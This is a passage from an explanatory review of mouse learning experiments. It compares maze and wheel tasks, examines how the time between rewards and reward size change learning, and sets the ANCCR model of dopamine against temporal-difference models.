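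The 9.5 bits include learning to go forward, which exploring mice already preferred to do, whether or not they could get water in the maze. A mouse that never turned back at a junction would need only 6 bits to pick out one dead end from 64. Mice do sometimes turn back, and the best model that Rosenberg and colleagues fitted to the mice's exploration left 1.24 bits of uncertainty at each junction, or 7.4 bits over six junctions.

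The comparison of learning speeds depends even more on what we count as experience. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that a mouse at the wheel needs about 5,000 rewards. They also estimate that mice learn less than 1 bit a month at the wheel and about 10 bits an hour in the labyrinth, a 6,000-fold difference. But the month includes the wheel mice's time in their cages, while the hour includes only time in the labyrinth. At 90 minutes a day, 18.4 days of training come to at most 28 hours at the wheel. We can also measure experience in choices, and a mouse in the labyrinth makes about 2,000 an hour.

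| Measure of experience | Wheel (1 bit) | Labyrinth (9.5 bits) | Labyrinth faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | about 5,000 | about 10 | about 4,750 times |
| Hours in the apparatus | at most 28 | about 1 | up to 260 times |
| Choices | about 10,800 | about 2,000 | about 50 times |

With 6 bits instead of 9.5, each ratio falls by more than a third. The thousand-fold claim therefore holds for rewards but not for hours or choices, although the labyrinth mice learned faster by every measure. Rewards would be the right measure if mice learned only from rewards, but a thirsty mouse can also learn from an empty dead end, or from finding out which corridors connect. The mice also hadn't mastered the labyrinth after ten rewards, as they were still making over a third as many errors as at the start. And counting the wheel task as a single bit leaves out much of what those mice had to learn, such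 as that the wheel moves the patch.

### Scent trails and sudden insight

Reviewers questioned several claims in *Mice in a labyrinth* before publication, and eLife published their comments with the replies. One major concern was that a mouse might leave a scent as it brushed against the walls and later follow its own trail without having to remember the route.

Rosenberg and colleagues responded with an experiment on four mice that already knew the way to the water. They rotated the whole maze 180 degrees for two mice and only its floor for the other two, keeping the water in its old position. Any scent trail on the rotated parts now led to the dead end on the opposite side. Three mice still went to the real water first, and the fourth visited the opposite dead end once before finding it. The rotation affected the mice for an hour or more. They visited the opposite dead end 1.8 times as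 often as before and collected about 30% fewer rewards, but they still went to the real water five times as often as to the dead end. Trained mice apparently notice marks in the maze but can manage without them. But these mice had already spent at least six hours in the maze, so scent may still have helped them learn the route.

The mistakes of the ten thirsty mice in the main experiment are another clue. The same opposite dead end was one of the places they went most often. A mouse that remembered the route as a series of turns would end up there if it got only the first turn wrong, but a mouse following a scent or tracking the direction of the water should not. The clue is not strong, because before the rotation, the four mice in the rotation test had gone there no more often than chance would predict.

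The reviewers also found a flaw in the evidence for "sudden insight". One mouse found the water after 75 seconds in the maze. At 1,380 seconds its rate of drinking jumped fivefold, and at 2,070 seconds it suddenly began to make five times as many long, direct trips to the water, through more than six junctions. The original analysis compared a sudden step in such records with a curve that kept rising. But the 90-second pause limited the mice to 40 rewards an hour, so a curve that kept rising would fit badly even if they had learned gradually. Rosenberg and colleagues instead fitted an S-shaped curve that could rise quickly or slowly and then level off. Five of the ten mice still showed a sudden increase in long trips, which the researchers could time to within about 200 seconds. The others improved more gradually.

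Rosenberg and colleagues consider these jumps a challenge to conventional RL, in which each reward changes behaviour only slightly. But small changes in value can produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose a learner always takes the action with the higher value. One action is worth 0.50, and the other starts at 0.40 and gains 0.01 per trial. The learner's behaviour stays the same for ten trials and then switches completely. This mechanism less easily explains why a mouse would improve from many parts of the maze at about the same time.

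### Finding the way home

After their first trip into the maze, most of the 19 mice ran home from a dead end without a wrong turn. They did not retrace their steps, and many of the routes in and out shared only the central junction. Rosenberg and colleagues call this one-shot learning. The reviewers suggested that simple habits might explain it, such as reversing only at dead ends and tending to avoid corridors that smelled of the mouse's own recent passage. Rosenberg and colleagues replied that most mice had visited some areas several times and others not at all. On almost all of the first runs home, the mice also entered a recently visited place when they could have gone somewhere new.

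The odds of getting six junctions right by chance, 1 in 729, make the runs home look more surprising than they are. Rosenberg and colleagues define a run home as the last direct stretch of a trip, and a mouse may leave many dead ends before one departure happens to take it to the exit. The mice also went forward through junctions about five times in six. If half of those forward moves led toward the exit, a mouse would get from a dead end to the exit without a wrong turn about 1 time in 190. A better test would compare the number of dead ends each mouse visited before it left with the number for a simulated mouse that had the same turning habits but no memory.

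### Exploring and learning without a reward

The mice that got no water in the maze explored it about as much as the thirsty ones, spending 44% of the night there compared with 47%. In both groups, a mouse typically made about 83 visits to dead ends before it had seen half of them. A simulated mouse that turned at random needed about 139, and a perfect searcher would need 32. Even the thirsty mice went exploring after about 90% of their drinks. The reviewers wondered whether the 90-second pause had encouraged this, but Rosenberg and colleagues pointed out that a mouse could have waited by the hole.

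Much of this efficiency comes from a few habits. The mice preferred to keep going forward, to alternate left and right turns, and to turn off a straight corridor into a side branch. A simulated mouse with the same habits was 87% as efficient as the real ones, although it remembered only its last move. The strength of these habits varied by only about 3% from mouse to mouse. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the habits may be innate, since mice live in tunnels and their genes strongly influence how they dig them.

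None of this shows whether the unrewarded mice had also learned the layout of the maze. Tolman and Honzik tested this in rats in 1930. Each rat ran a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11 on. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12, after a single reward, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

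Simple temporal-difference learning does not predict such a sudden improvement, because each meal would carry the value only one step further back from the food. A model-based learner can learn how the corridors connect without any reward, then add the food to its model on finding it. The evidence is imperfect, because the rats without food also improved a little. Reaching the end may have been slightly rewarding even without food, for instance if the experimenter then took the rat out of the maze. Food might later have strengthened preferences the rats had already learned from this weak reward, much as the factor κ in the previous section strengthens the pull of a cue.

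### A smell that exists only in the brain

Three years after the labyrinth study, the same group proposed a way for a brain to build and use such a map (Zhang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Endotaxis*). Animals can follow a smell by trying different directions and going where it is stronger. In their model, a mouse does the same with a "virtual odor" that its own brain produces.

In the model, each place in the maze has a cell that fires when the mouse is there and activates a partner called a map cell. When the mouse moves from one place to the next, the two map cells immediately form a full-strength connection. Activity spreads through these connections and weakens with distance along the corridors. When the mouse finds water, a goal cell stores the current pattern of map cell activity. The closer the mouse later gets to the water, the more the pattern resembles the stored one and the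 more strongly the goal cell fires. At each junction the mouse samples the possible directions and follows the strongest signal.

Let D be the number of steps to the goal and g the gain of the map cells, meaning how strongly they pass on what they receive. For small values of g, the signal is approximately:

signal ≈ g^(2 + D)

With g = 0.1, the signal becomes ten times weaker with every step away from the goal and is soon lost in the random variation of the cells' firing. A larger g carries the signal further, but if g is above about 0.38 in this maze, the signal no longer reflects distance. With g = 0.33 and 1% noise, simulated mice always found the shortest route from up to nine steps away, and nearly always from twelve, the greatest distance in the maze.

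The model can also explain the first run home. The entrance becomes a goal before the mouse enters the labyrinth, and the mouse learns how the corridors connect as it explores. The signal then leads it back by the shortest path through the corridors it knows.

Zhang and colleagues describe Endotaxis as broadly a form of RL, in which the goal signal acts as a value but most of the learning needs no reward. Unlike a typical model-based learner, the mouse does not plan a route in advance. Endotaxis is closer to an RL method called the successor representation, which stores how soon and how often the learner is likely to reach each place from every other place. If the learner then finds a reward, it can immediately work out the value of every other place.

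Even model-free RL could learn a single route from a few rewards. Suppose a Q-learner with a learning rate of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 makes repeated trips along the correct route. The first drink gives the last choice a value of 1. On the second trip the choice before it gains a value of 0.9, and on the sixth trip the first choice gains a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. This learning rate works well in a maze that never changes, although one visit to the hole during the 90-second pause would erase the value of the last choice. Ten rewards can therefore be enough for RL. A direct run home on the first trip would be much harder for a model-free learner, because it has not yet learned values for the way out.

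Endotaxis, on the other hand, may learn too quickly. Once a simulated mouse has explored the maze, one drink can be enough for it to find the water from anywhere nearby, and later visits mainly strengthen the signal. The real mice needed about ten rewards to cut their errors by almost two-thirds. The mouse that found water after 75 seconds did not start making frequent long trips to it until it had spent another half hour in the maze. It may not have known enough of the maze, or it may not have been looking for water. The model does not explain how a mouse chooses its goal, and it assumes that the brain has a cell for each place as soon as the mouse arrives there.

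### A reward for exploring

An RL theorist might explain the exploration by adding a reward bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. If the bonus for the nth visit to a place is 1/√n, it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. Exploration should then fade as the maze becomes familiar, but the share of maze time that thirsty mice spent exploring fell only from 92% to 75% over the night.

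A bonus that recovers between visits would fit better. Zhang and colleagues added a similar "neglect" signal to Endotaxis, which draws the simulated mouse to places it has not visited recently. With this signal, the simulated mouse patrolled the whole maze perfectly in 252 steps, and the researchers had to add noise about as large as the signal to make it as inefficient as real mice.

Alternatively, mice may have a need to explore that builds up like thirst, as in the homeostatic theory. Rosenberg and colleagues found evidence against this. Mice were most likely to enter the maze soon after returning from it, when such a need should have been weakest, and their rate of entry fell to a quarter of that level over the next minute. Since a few turning habits account for most of the mice's efficiency, they may be following an innate policy for tunnels, without any bonus. This would not explain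 why they enter the maze in the first place.

### Mice that know more than they show

The mice at the steering wheel may have learned faster than their performance suggests. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019) trained mice to lick a spout for water after one tone and to hold back after another. Each day they also removed the spout for 20 to 40 trials, so the mice could not get water.

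After 1,500 to 2,000 trials, the mice seemed to have learned little. With the spout in place, they licked after 96% of the rewarded tones and 81% of the unrewarded ones. When the researchers removed the spout, the mice licked the air after 93% of the rewarded tones but 19% of the unrewarded ones. When the spout returned, they again licked after nearly every tone. Seven mice that the researchers followed throughout training took an average of 4,728 trials to reach expert performance with the spout and 1,765 without it. The mice also differed much less from one another without the spout, so much of the apparent difference in how fast they learned came from how they behaved when they could get water.

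A general reluctance to lick when there was no spout does not explain the result. Suppose that each tone produces an urge to lick that varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and that the mouse licks when the urge passes a threshold. If the threshold had risen enough to reduce licking after the unrewarded tone from 81% to 19%, licking after the rewarded tone should have fallen from 96% to about 50%, but it fell only to 93%. Kuchibhotla and colleagues found similar effects in rats and in two ferrets, and in mice that pressed a lever and saw the spout only when it delivered water. Removing reinforcement also does not always make animals less active. In an experiment with shocks, rats without reinforcement pressed a lever for food more often after a safe signal.

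The effect may have a different cause in people. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (2022) also found that people performed better without feedback, but attributed the improvement to a weaker general tendency to act, not to hidden knowledge.

Kuchibhotla and colleagues reproduced their results with an RL model in which the mouse updated its values only on trials with the spout in place, whether or not it got water. Removing the spout did not alter these values but changed how the model turned them into actions. The model fit best when this change was in the strength of the signals that hold back a response. Licking after both tones also makes some sense early in training, because a mouse that is still unsure which tone is which gets more water by licking than by holding back.

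A learning curve therefore measures both what an animal has learned and how it uses that knowledge. This matters when researchers infer learning rules from choices, as in the later section on rats and mice choosing between two options. But the delay between learning a task and showing it explains only a small part of the gap between the wheel and the labyrinth. The mice in the tone experiment knew the task about 2.7 times sooner than they showed it. If the same were true at the wheel, mice would still need about 2,700 trials, instead of 7,400, to learn which way to turn.

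### Why the wheel takes so long

The delay between a choice and its result cannot explain the difference. A mouse at the wheel finds out at once whether it chose correctly, while a mouse that takes a wrong turn at the labyrinth's first junction may not find out until it reaches a dead end five junctions later. If the main difficulty were working out which choice was wrong, the labyrinth should take longer to learn than the wheel.

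The required action may matter more. Running through tunnels is natural for a mouse, while turning a wheel to move stripes on a screen is not. Bolles made a similar argument about rats, which readily flee from shock but struggle to press a lever. The mice without a reward used the same turning habits, which is some evidence, apart from the speed of learning, that moving through the labyrinth came naturally. But rodents can learn quickly in tasks without tunnels. Rosenberg and colleagues note that rats in older experiments, which used problem boxes as well as mazes, also needed about ten successes to learn about ten decisions.

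Restraint might slow learning by causing stress or by leaving the mouse few ways to explore. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a mouse at the wheel can explore only by giving the wrong answer. This might explain why trained mice still got 9.5% of the easy trials wrong, although lapses of attention would produce the same errors. The two studies cannot show how much restraint matters, because they also differed in the cue, the action and the layout of the task. An experimenter could test this by letting mice run freely to a single junction where a striped patch showed which way to turn. If they still needed thousands of trials, neither restraint nor an unnatural action could be the main cause of the slow learning.

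Learning the map probably explains much of the difference in the number of rewards. In the labyrinth, what a mouse learns on an unrewarded trip can help it reach the water later. At the wheel there is no layout to learn, and the mouse's choice has little effect on where the next patch appears. This fits the fact that the gap is about 50-fold when we count choices but several thousand-fold when we count rewards.

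The rewards also differed. Each reward in the labyrinth gave a mouse ten to twenty times as much water as one at the wheel, but the mouse then had to wait at least 90 seconds for more. A mouse at the wheel could earn another drop within seconds.

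## How the time between rewards changes learning in mice

Mice in the labyrinth waited much longer between rewards than mice at the wheel. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule and the simplest forms of temporal-difference (TD) learning, this spacing makes no difference. Each pairing of a cue with a reward removes the same fraction of the prediction error, so more pairings mean more learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested whether spacing matters in mice learning that a tone predicts sugar water. Mice that got a tenth as many pairings per hour learned about ten times as much from each one.

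### A tone every minute or every ten minutes

Burke and colleagues placed thirsty mice in front of a spout with their heads held still. A tone sounded for a quarter of a second, and one second after it ended the spout delivered 2 to 3 microlitres of sugar water, whatever the mouse did. The next tone came about 60 seconds later for one group of 19 mice and about 600 seconds later for another group of 19. Both groups trained for about an hour a day, so the first group got 50 pairings of tone and sugar water a day and the second got six. As the mice learned, they began to lick between the tone and the sugar water. The researchers counted a mouse as having learned at the trial where this early licking began to rise sharply.

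The researchers considered three hypotheses. The first was that waiting longer than 60 seconds might add nothing, because 60 seconds is already long compared with the delay between tone and water. The 600-second mice would then need as many trials as the 60-second mice and about ten times as many hours. The second was that longer waits might help a little, much as students learn more by spreading out their study, so that mice needed perhaps 90 trials instead of 100. The third was that learning per trial grows in proportion to the wait, in which case the 600-second mice would need a tenth as many trials and the same total time.

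The results matched the proportional rule. The 60-second mice took 94 trials on average and the 600-second mice took 8.8. Including the tone and three seconds for drinking, rewards came 64.25 seconds apart in one group and 604.25 seconds apart in the other:

94 × 64.25 seconds ≈ 1 hour 41 minutes

8.8 × 604.25 seconds ≈ 1 hour 29 minutes

If every trial taught the same amount, the 600-second mice would also have needed 94 trials, which would have taken nearly 16 hours. Burke and colleagues trained three smaller groups with other waits:

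| Wait between trials | Trials to learn | Trials × time between rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 3 hours 36 minutes |

The rule did not hold when the wait was an hour. It predicted learning after 1.3 trials, but the five mice in that group took 3.6. A *Publisher Correction* of August 2026 realigned the lick plots for one of these mice and did not change the results.

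Mice that waited 60 seconds between rewards ended up licking about as often as mice that waited 600 seconds, so the wait affected how fast they learned but not how strongly they responded in the end. The 60-second mice varied much more, and two of them never learned. Some apparent differences in ability between animals may therefore come from the training schedule.

The researchers also measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of 12 mice. The tone began to trigger dopamine release after 36 trials in the 60-second group and 3.6 in the 600-second group, in both cases well before it began to trigger licking. The same scaling appeared with punishment. Freely moving mice heard a 15-second tone before each shock. Those shocked every 135 seconds learned to freeze at the tone in a third as many pairings as those shocked every 45 seconds.

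### Ruling out other explanations

Mice that waited 600 seconds between rewards also drank less sugar water each day, so it may have stayed more attractive, and they had more nights to consolidate what they had learned. To test whether these differences mattered, Burke and colleagues gave 18 mice six trials a day with 60-second waits. After 40 trials, these mice licked no more than mice that had the same waits but more trials a day, and far less than the 600-second mice.

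Another possibility is that a mouse learns to expect water from the apparatus itself, and that this competes with learning about the tone. A long wait without water would weaken the competing expectation. To test this, the researchers gave six mice six closely spaced trials and then left them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes, but the mice still learned slowly. This group got about six rewards per hour in the apparatus, as the 600-second mice did, so the average rate of reward cannot explain the faster learning, which required waits between the rewards.

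In two other experiments, the researchers kept the 600-second schedule but added events between trials. In one, mice heard a different tone about once a minute, never followed by water, and learned about the rewarded tone in nine trials. In the other, mice got two drops of chocolate milk between sugar-water trials. They should have needed about 27 trials if the time since any reward set the learning rate, and 8.5 if only the time between drops of sugar water mattered. They took 12, so they seem to have kept the two rewards mostly, but not completely, separate.

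In all these groups, water followed every rewarded tone, so longer gaps between rewards also meant longer gaps between those tones. To separate the two, Burke and colleagues kept the 60-second wait but gave water after only half of the tones, which doubled the time between rewards. The mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94. When water followed only a tenth of the tones, a dopamine response to the tone emerged after a median of five rewards, close to the four that the 600-second mice needed.

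The half-rewarded mice heard 87 tones before learning, about as many as the 94 heard by the fully rewarded 60-second mice. This result alone would also fit the idea that mice learn something from every tone, rewarded or not, but that idea would not explain why the 600-second mice needed only nine tones.

The time between rewards could explain only part of why mice need so many more rewards at the wheel than in the labyrinth. Rewards were at least 90 seconds apart in the labyrinth and about ten seconds apart for trained mice at the wheel. If the rule applied to both tasks, each reward in the labyrinth would be about ten times as effective. But the labyrinth mice needed about 500 times fewer rewards, so a 50-fold difference would remain. The rule may also not apply to these tasks, because Burke and colleagues tested Pavlovian but not instrumental conditioning. They suspect that repetition matters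 more when an animal must make a precise movement or tell apart similar cues, such as notes of 440 and 444 hertz.

### Learning backwards from a reward

Burke and colleagues explain the spacing rule with a model that their laboratory had already published in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022). The model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. A TD learner estimates how much reward will follow a cue, whereas an ANCCR learner looks back, when a reward arrives, for cues that came before it. Jeong and colleagues call this retrospective learning and argue that it is less demanding, because meaningful rewards are much rarer than the sights and sounds that might predict them.

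The two directions can give different answers. Suppose a mouse hears 50 tones in an hour and sugar water follows 25 of them. A tone came before every reward, so the probability of a tone given a reward is 1, but the probability of a reward given a tone is only 0.5. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(reward | tone) = p(tone | reward) × p(reward) / p(tone)

Here there are half as many rewards as tones, so the answer is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

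The model works in five steps:

1. Each tone leaves a fading eligibility trace, E. When a reward arrives, the learner updates a stored association, M, between the reward and the tone: M becomes M + α(E − M).
2. The learner also keeps a running average of the tone's trace at all times, with or without a reward, and subtracts it from M. The result measures how much more often the tone comes before a reward than chance would predict.
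3. Using a version of Bayes' rule, the learner converts this backward measure into a forward one. A weighted average of the two is the net contingency.
4. Once the net contingency passes a threshold, the learner treats the tone as a cause of the reward. It then learns the delay between them and begins to act on it.
5. The learner adjusts the net contingency for causes it already knows, which reproduces blocking.

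In this theory, dopamine signals the adjusted net contingency to the rest of the brain, marking an event as important and its causes as worth learning.

The spacing rule follows from the use of Bayes' rule. The conversion makes sense only if M and the running averages cover the same stretch of the past. It would be a mistake to combine an association learned over the last hour with averages from the last minute, since conditions may have changed in between. The averages update continually, but M updates only when a reward arrives. If rewards become ten times rarer, M gets a tenth as many updates, so each update must be about ten times as large. If the averages have a learning rate of α₀ and update every dt seconds, the learning rate for M must be:

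α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(time between rewards / dt)

In the version that best fitted the mice, α₀ was 0.00004 and dt was 0.2 seconds. This makes α about 0.013 when rewards come 64 seconds apart and 0.11 when they come 604 seconds apart. If the tone's trace is the same at every reward, the fraction of the learning still to come after n rewards is:

(1 − α)ⁿ = (1 − α₀)^(n × time between rewards / dt)

How much mice learn depends on the total training time, which is the number of rewards multiplied by the time between them. Mice therefore learn as much from ten rewards a minute apart as from one reward after ten minutes.

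Vijay Namboodiri, who led the research, told PsyPost (*Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*) that the group noticed this implication soon after publishing the model in 2022 and then tested it. A prediction made before the experiment is better evidence than a model fitted afterwards. Burke and colleagues also fitted several rival models. A TD model that represents the time between trials needed more total training time as the waits grew, whatever settings they tried. So did an older model in which a recent cue or reward temporarily weakens the effect of the next one. When they made the TD model's learning rate increase with the time between rewards, it fitted almost as well as ANCCR. They call that change ad hoc because a TD learner updates at every moment, not only at rewards, so there is no obvious reason for its learning rate to depend on the time between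 rewards. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed learning rate than against prediction errors in general.

ANCCR is also incomplete, because Jeong and colleagues assume that a mouse knows the time between rewards but do not explain how. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues say in the published reviews of *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* that they have no rule for how the brain adjusts the related time constant of the eligibility trace from moment to moment. This matters because the 600-second mice showed a dopamine response to the tone after fewer than four rewards, when they had experienced only two or three intervals. The model also has to explain why 55 minutes of waiting after the day's last reward did not count as a long interval.

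Another possible explanation is that the brain replays the last pairing many times during a long wait, so that one real trial teaches as much as ten. Burke and colleagues argue that the unrewarded tones should then have interfered with learning, since the mice heard them far more often and would have replayed them too. But if the brain mainly replays experiences that ended in reward, replay might be how it learns retrospectively. Something similar may happen when mice fall ill after tasting a new flavour, since the sickness reactivates the neurons that responded to the flavour half an hour earlier.

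### Timing theories of conditioning

Psychologists had linked learning to the spacing of rewards long before ANCCR. Randy Gallistel and John Gibbon argued in 2000 that animals do not gradually strengthen an association on each trial. Instead, they measure time, estimate how often rewards come during the cue and in the background, and respond once the first rate exceeds the second by enough. Harris and Gallistel, in *Information, certainty, and learning*, describe the key quantity, informativeness, with the example of thunder and lightning. Lightning says more about when thunder will come if thunderclaps are far apart and each follows its flash quickly:

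informativeness = time between rewards / time from cue to reward

Informativeness is 64.25 / 1.25, or about 51, for the 60-second mice and about 483 for the 600-second mice. If the number of rewards an animal needs to learn is inversely proportional to informativeness, the 600-second mice should need about a ninth as many, which is close to what Burke and colleagues found. Multiplying every interval by the same number leaves informativeness unchanged, so it should not affect how many trials an animal needs, a property called timescale invariance.

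Gallistel and Gibbon found that pigeons needed roughly 300 × T / I rewards to learn to peck a lit key, where T is the length of the cue and I is the wait between trials. For the mice that waited 60 seconds between trials, this formula predicts about six rewards, but they needed 94. The number of rewards may be proportional to T / I across species and tasks, but the constant clearly varies.

Timing theory and ANCCR make different predictions when only some tones are followed by water. If water follows half of the tones, the total time per reward doubles, and so does the time per reward spent between tone and expected water. Informativeness, the ratio of the two, is still 128.5 / 2.5, or about 51, so timing theory predicts that the mice will need as many rewards as before. They needed half as many, as ANCCR predicts. Burke and colleagues mention that others have suggested a version of timing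 theory in which rewards trigger learning, which might explain this result.

Timing theory is compatible with learning from errors. Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, starts with the Rescorla-Wagner rule and adds the apparatus as a cue that is always present. A longer wait between rewards weakens the value of the apparatus and strengthens that of the tone, but the two changes cancel, so an animal that responds to their sum behaves no differently. Gershman shows that a very similar error-correcting rule can estimate the rates that timing theory needs. To account for spacing effects, though, the animal must respond to how much the cue raises the rate of reward above the background, not to the total. Burke and colleagues count this model among those that the partial-reward result contradicts, but the model still shows that a failure to predict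 spacing effects may come from the rule for responding rather than the rule for learning.

### Does dopamine carry a prediction error?

Jeong and colleagues built ANCCR partly to challenge the view that dopamine signals a prediction error. Simulations with the model reproduced many classic results, including blocking and the effects of reward size and probability. The researchers then looked for situations where the two theories' predictions differ and ran 11 tests on dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens.

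In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, every 12 seconds on average. The dopamine response to the drops grew with experience in every mouse. A prediction error should instead be largest at the first drop, when the mouse expects nothing, and then shrink a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar water in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn that they liked sugar water. ANCCR predicts the increase, because its response to a reward depends on a memory of earlier rewards that starts out empty.

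In another test, mice learned that water came three seconds after a cue began, and then the researchers permanently changed the delay to nine seconds. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the value of the cue should fall from 0.73 to 0.39. The mice soon adjusted when they licked, but their dopamine response to the cue did not change significantly. The researchers also trained other mice with one cue followed by a second cue and then sugar water, and suppressed dopamine activity from the second cue until the reward. All of these mice learned the sequence, although the researchers' TD simulation predicted that they would learn nothing.

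In standard TD learning, the response to the tone and the dip when a reward fails to come should develop together, because both depend on the tone's learned value. But in the half-rewarded mice in the 2026 study, the response to the tone emerged after 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after 107. ANCCR predicts this order, because it treats a missing reward as meaningful only after the animal has learned that the tone causes the reward. Burke and colleagues accept that a TD model could produce the same order if it learned the association before the timing of the reward.

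TD learning assigns values to states, the situations that the animal distinguishes. The main difficulty in this dispute is that a theorist can choose those states. Jeong and colleagues tested conventional choices and admit that they cannot rule out all the others. They regard this flexibility as a weakness of TD theory because it makes the theory very hard to refute.

### A defence of temporal-difference learning

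Defenders of TD learning answered with an experiment on contingency degradation, in which extra rewards arrive without the cue while the cue is followed by reward as often as before. Robert Rescorla had shown in the 1960s that animals stop reacting to a cue for shock if shocks are just as common without it. In a TD model whose states cover only the time from cue to reward, extra rewards should not change the response to the cue. Jeong and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials and found that the dopamine response to the cue declined, as ANCCR predicts. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, taught rats that two cues led to different foods, then also gave one of the foods without a cue. The rats approached less in response to the cue for that food.

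In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) added a control that the earlier experiments lacked. They taught mice that water followed odour A 75% of the time and never followed odour B. Another 40% of trials had neither odour nor water. Some mice then got water without warning on three-quarters of these blank trials. Other mice got the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it.

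The unannounced water reduced both licking and the dopamine response to odour A. The announced water reduced the dopamine response less and did not reduce licking. Yet the usual measure of contingency, the probability of water with odour A minus the probability without it, fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups.

Qian and colleagues explain the difference by giving value to the wait between trials. In TD learning, the dopamine response to odour A is the value after the odour minus the value just before it. Suppose that the next trial starts in two seconds, that water comes three seconds after its odour, and that unannounced water comes as soon as the trial starts. Each second of delay multiplies value by 0.9. If we ignore later trials, the values are:

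| Condition | Just before odour A | After odour A | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra water | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Unannounced extra water | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Announced extra water | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Odour A is worth the same throughout, but it is less of an improvement when the mouse already expects water soon. Water announced by odour C adds less to the value before odour A because the mouse still has to wait for odour C and then for the water.

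In their preferred model, the mouse does not know exactly when the next trial will start, but grows more confident over time that it is near. The licking supports this, since mice that were getting unannounced water stopped licking when they smelled odour B, then slowly began again as the next trial approached. To address the objection that they had tailored the states to fit the result, Qian and colleagues trained artificial neural networks by TD learning with only the odours and water as input. The networks reproduced the main results, and their internal activity came to resemble the states in the model. The researchers acknowledge that a brain could not train itself the way they trained the networks.

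ANCCR works backwards from rewards, and odour A came before half of the rewards in both groups, so ANCCR cannot easily tell the groups apart. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none reproduced the pattern. Their TD models also predicted the results of Garr and colleagues. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same issue, concluded that the study reaffirmed the prediction-error theory.

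The study shows that contingency degradation is no longer evidence against TD learning, but it does not explain the spacing result, which appeared the following year. Qian and colleagues note that TD models with fixed learning settings lack timescale invariance, and suggest that adjustable settings like ANCCR's might improve them.

How dopamine affects licking is also unsettled. Four of Qian's co-authors argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) that bursts of dopamine help produce the response to a cue, as well as helping the animal learn the cue's value. This could explain why licking and dopamine fell together when the extra water came without warning. But dopamine cannot be the only influence on licking. In the experiment by Burke and colleagues, the half-rewarded mice licked less than half as much as the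 fully rewarded ones, although their dopamine responses to the tone were about the same size. Two of them developed a dopamine response but never learned to lick.

### An experiment that could separate the theories

ANCCR explains the effects of spacing and partial reward but not why announced rewards do less harm than unannounced ones. TD learning with suitable states explains that difference but needs an added rule to explain the effect of spacing. An experiment could combine the two designs. All the mice would hear a tone followed by sugar water every ten minutes. One group would get nothing else, another would also get unannounced sugar water about once a minute, and a third would get the same extra sugar water after a different tone.

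According to ANCCR, the time between drops of sugar water sets the learning rate, whether or not a cue announces them. Both groups given extra water should therefore learn about the original tone about equally slowly, and much more slowly than the group without it. If the value of the wait matters instead, as in the model of Qian and colleagues, mice given announced water should respond to the original tone sooner than mice given unannounced water. The chocolate milk experiment does not show which explanation is right, because the mice could tell milk from sugar water. If mice given announced sugar water still learned about the original tone in about nine trials, ANCCR's explanation of the spacing rule would be wrong, even though the rule itself had held.

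## How the size of the reward changes learning in mice

Burke and colleagues varied the time between rewards but kept each drop at 2 to 3 microlitres, a normal size for experiments on mice. Gong, Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Reward magnitude determines reinforcement learning efficiency*, gave thirsty mice rewards 10 to 100 times larger than usual. In three quite different tasks, the mice could learn from a tenth as many trials or fewer. Gong and colleagues argue that the size of a reward affects the learning rate in animals, unlike in simple RL models.

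### Why laboratories use small rewards

A thirsty mouse stops working once it has drunk enough, so an experimenter can give it many small rewards or a few large ones. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, limited mice to 1.2 millilitres of water a day before training, then rewarded them with 3 microlitres at a time. The full daily ration would provide 400 rewards of that size, 40 that were ten times as large, or four that were 100 times as large.

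If animals learn mainly through repetition, it makes sense to give small rewards so that they complete more trials. According to Gong and colleagues, essentially all laboratories that train mice on modern navigation, movement and decision tasks use rewards that each provide less than 1% of what a mouse needs in a day. Even with small rewards, some mice in pilot experiments by Coddington and colleagues began to respond less after 150 to 200 trials, when they had drunk at most half of a day's ration.

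### Learning from a few large drinks

Larger rewards made mice learn faster in all three tasks without noticeably changing how well they performed in the end. In one task, the mice had to find a hidden target. In another, they had to learn to reach out and pull, which took effort. The third was a decision task that mice normally need more than 10,000 trials to learn, and the researchers built a replica of the International Brain Laboratory's steering wheel for it.

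The hidden target produced the most striking results. Mice learned the task in one day, after fewer than ten large rewards, according to Neuroscience News' *Large Rewards Accelerate Learning Speed by Extending Brain Signals*. The paper's summary makes a weaker claim, that some mice needed only a few rewards, and describes this as the upper limit of the effect. With standard rewards, mice need hundreds or thousands.

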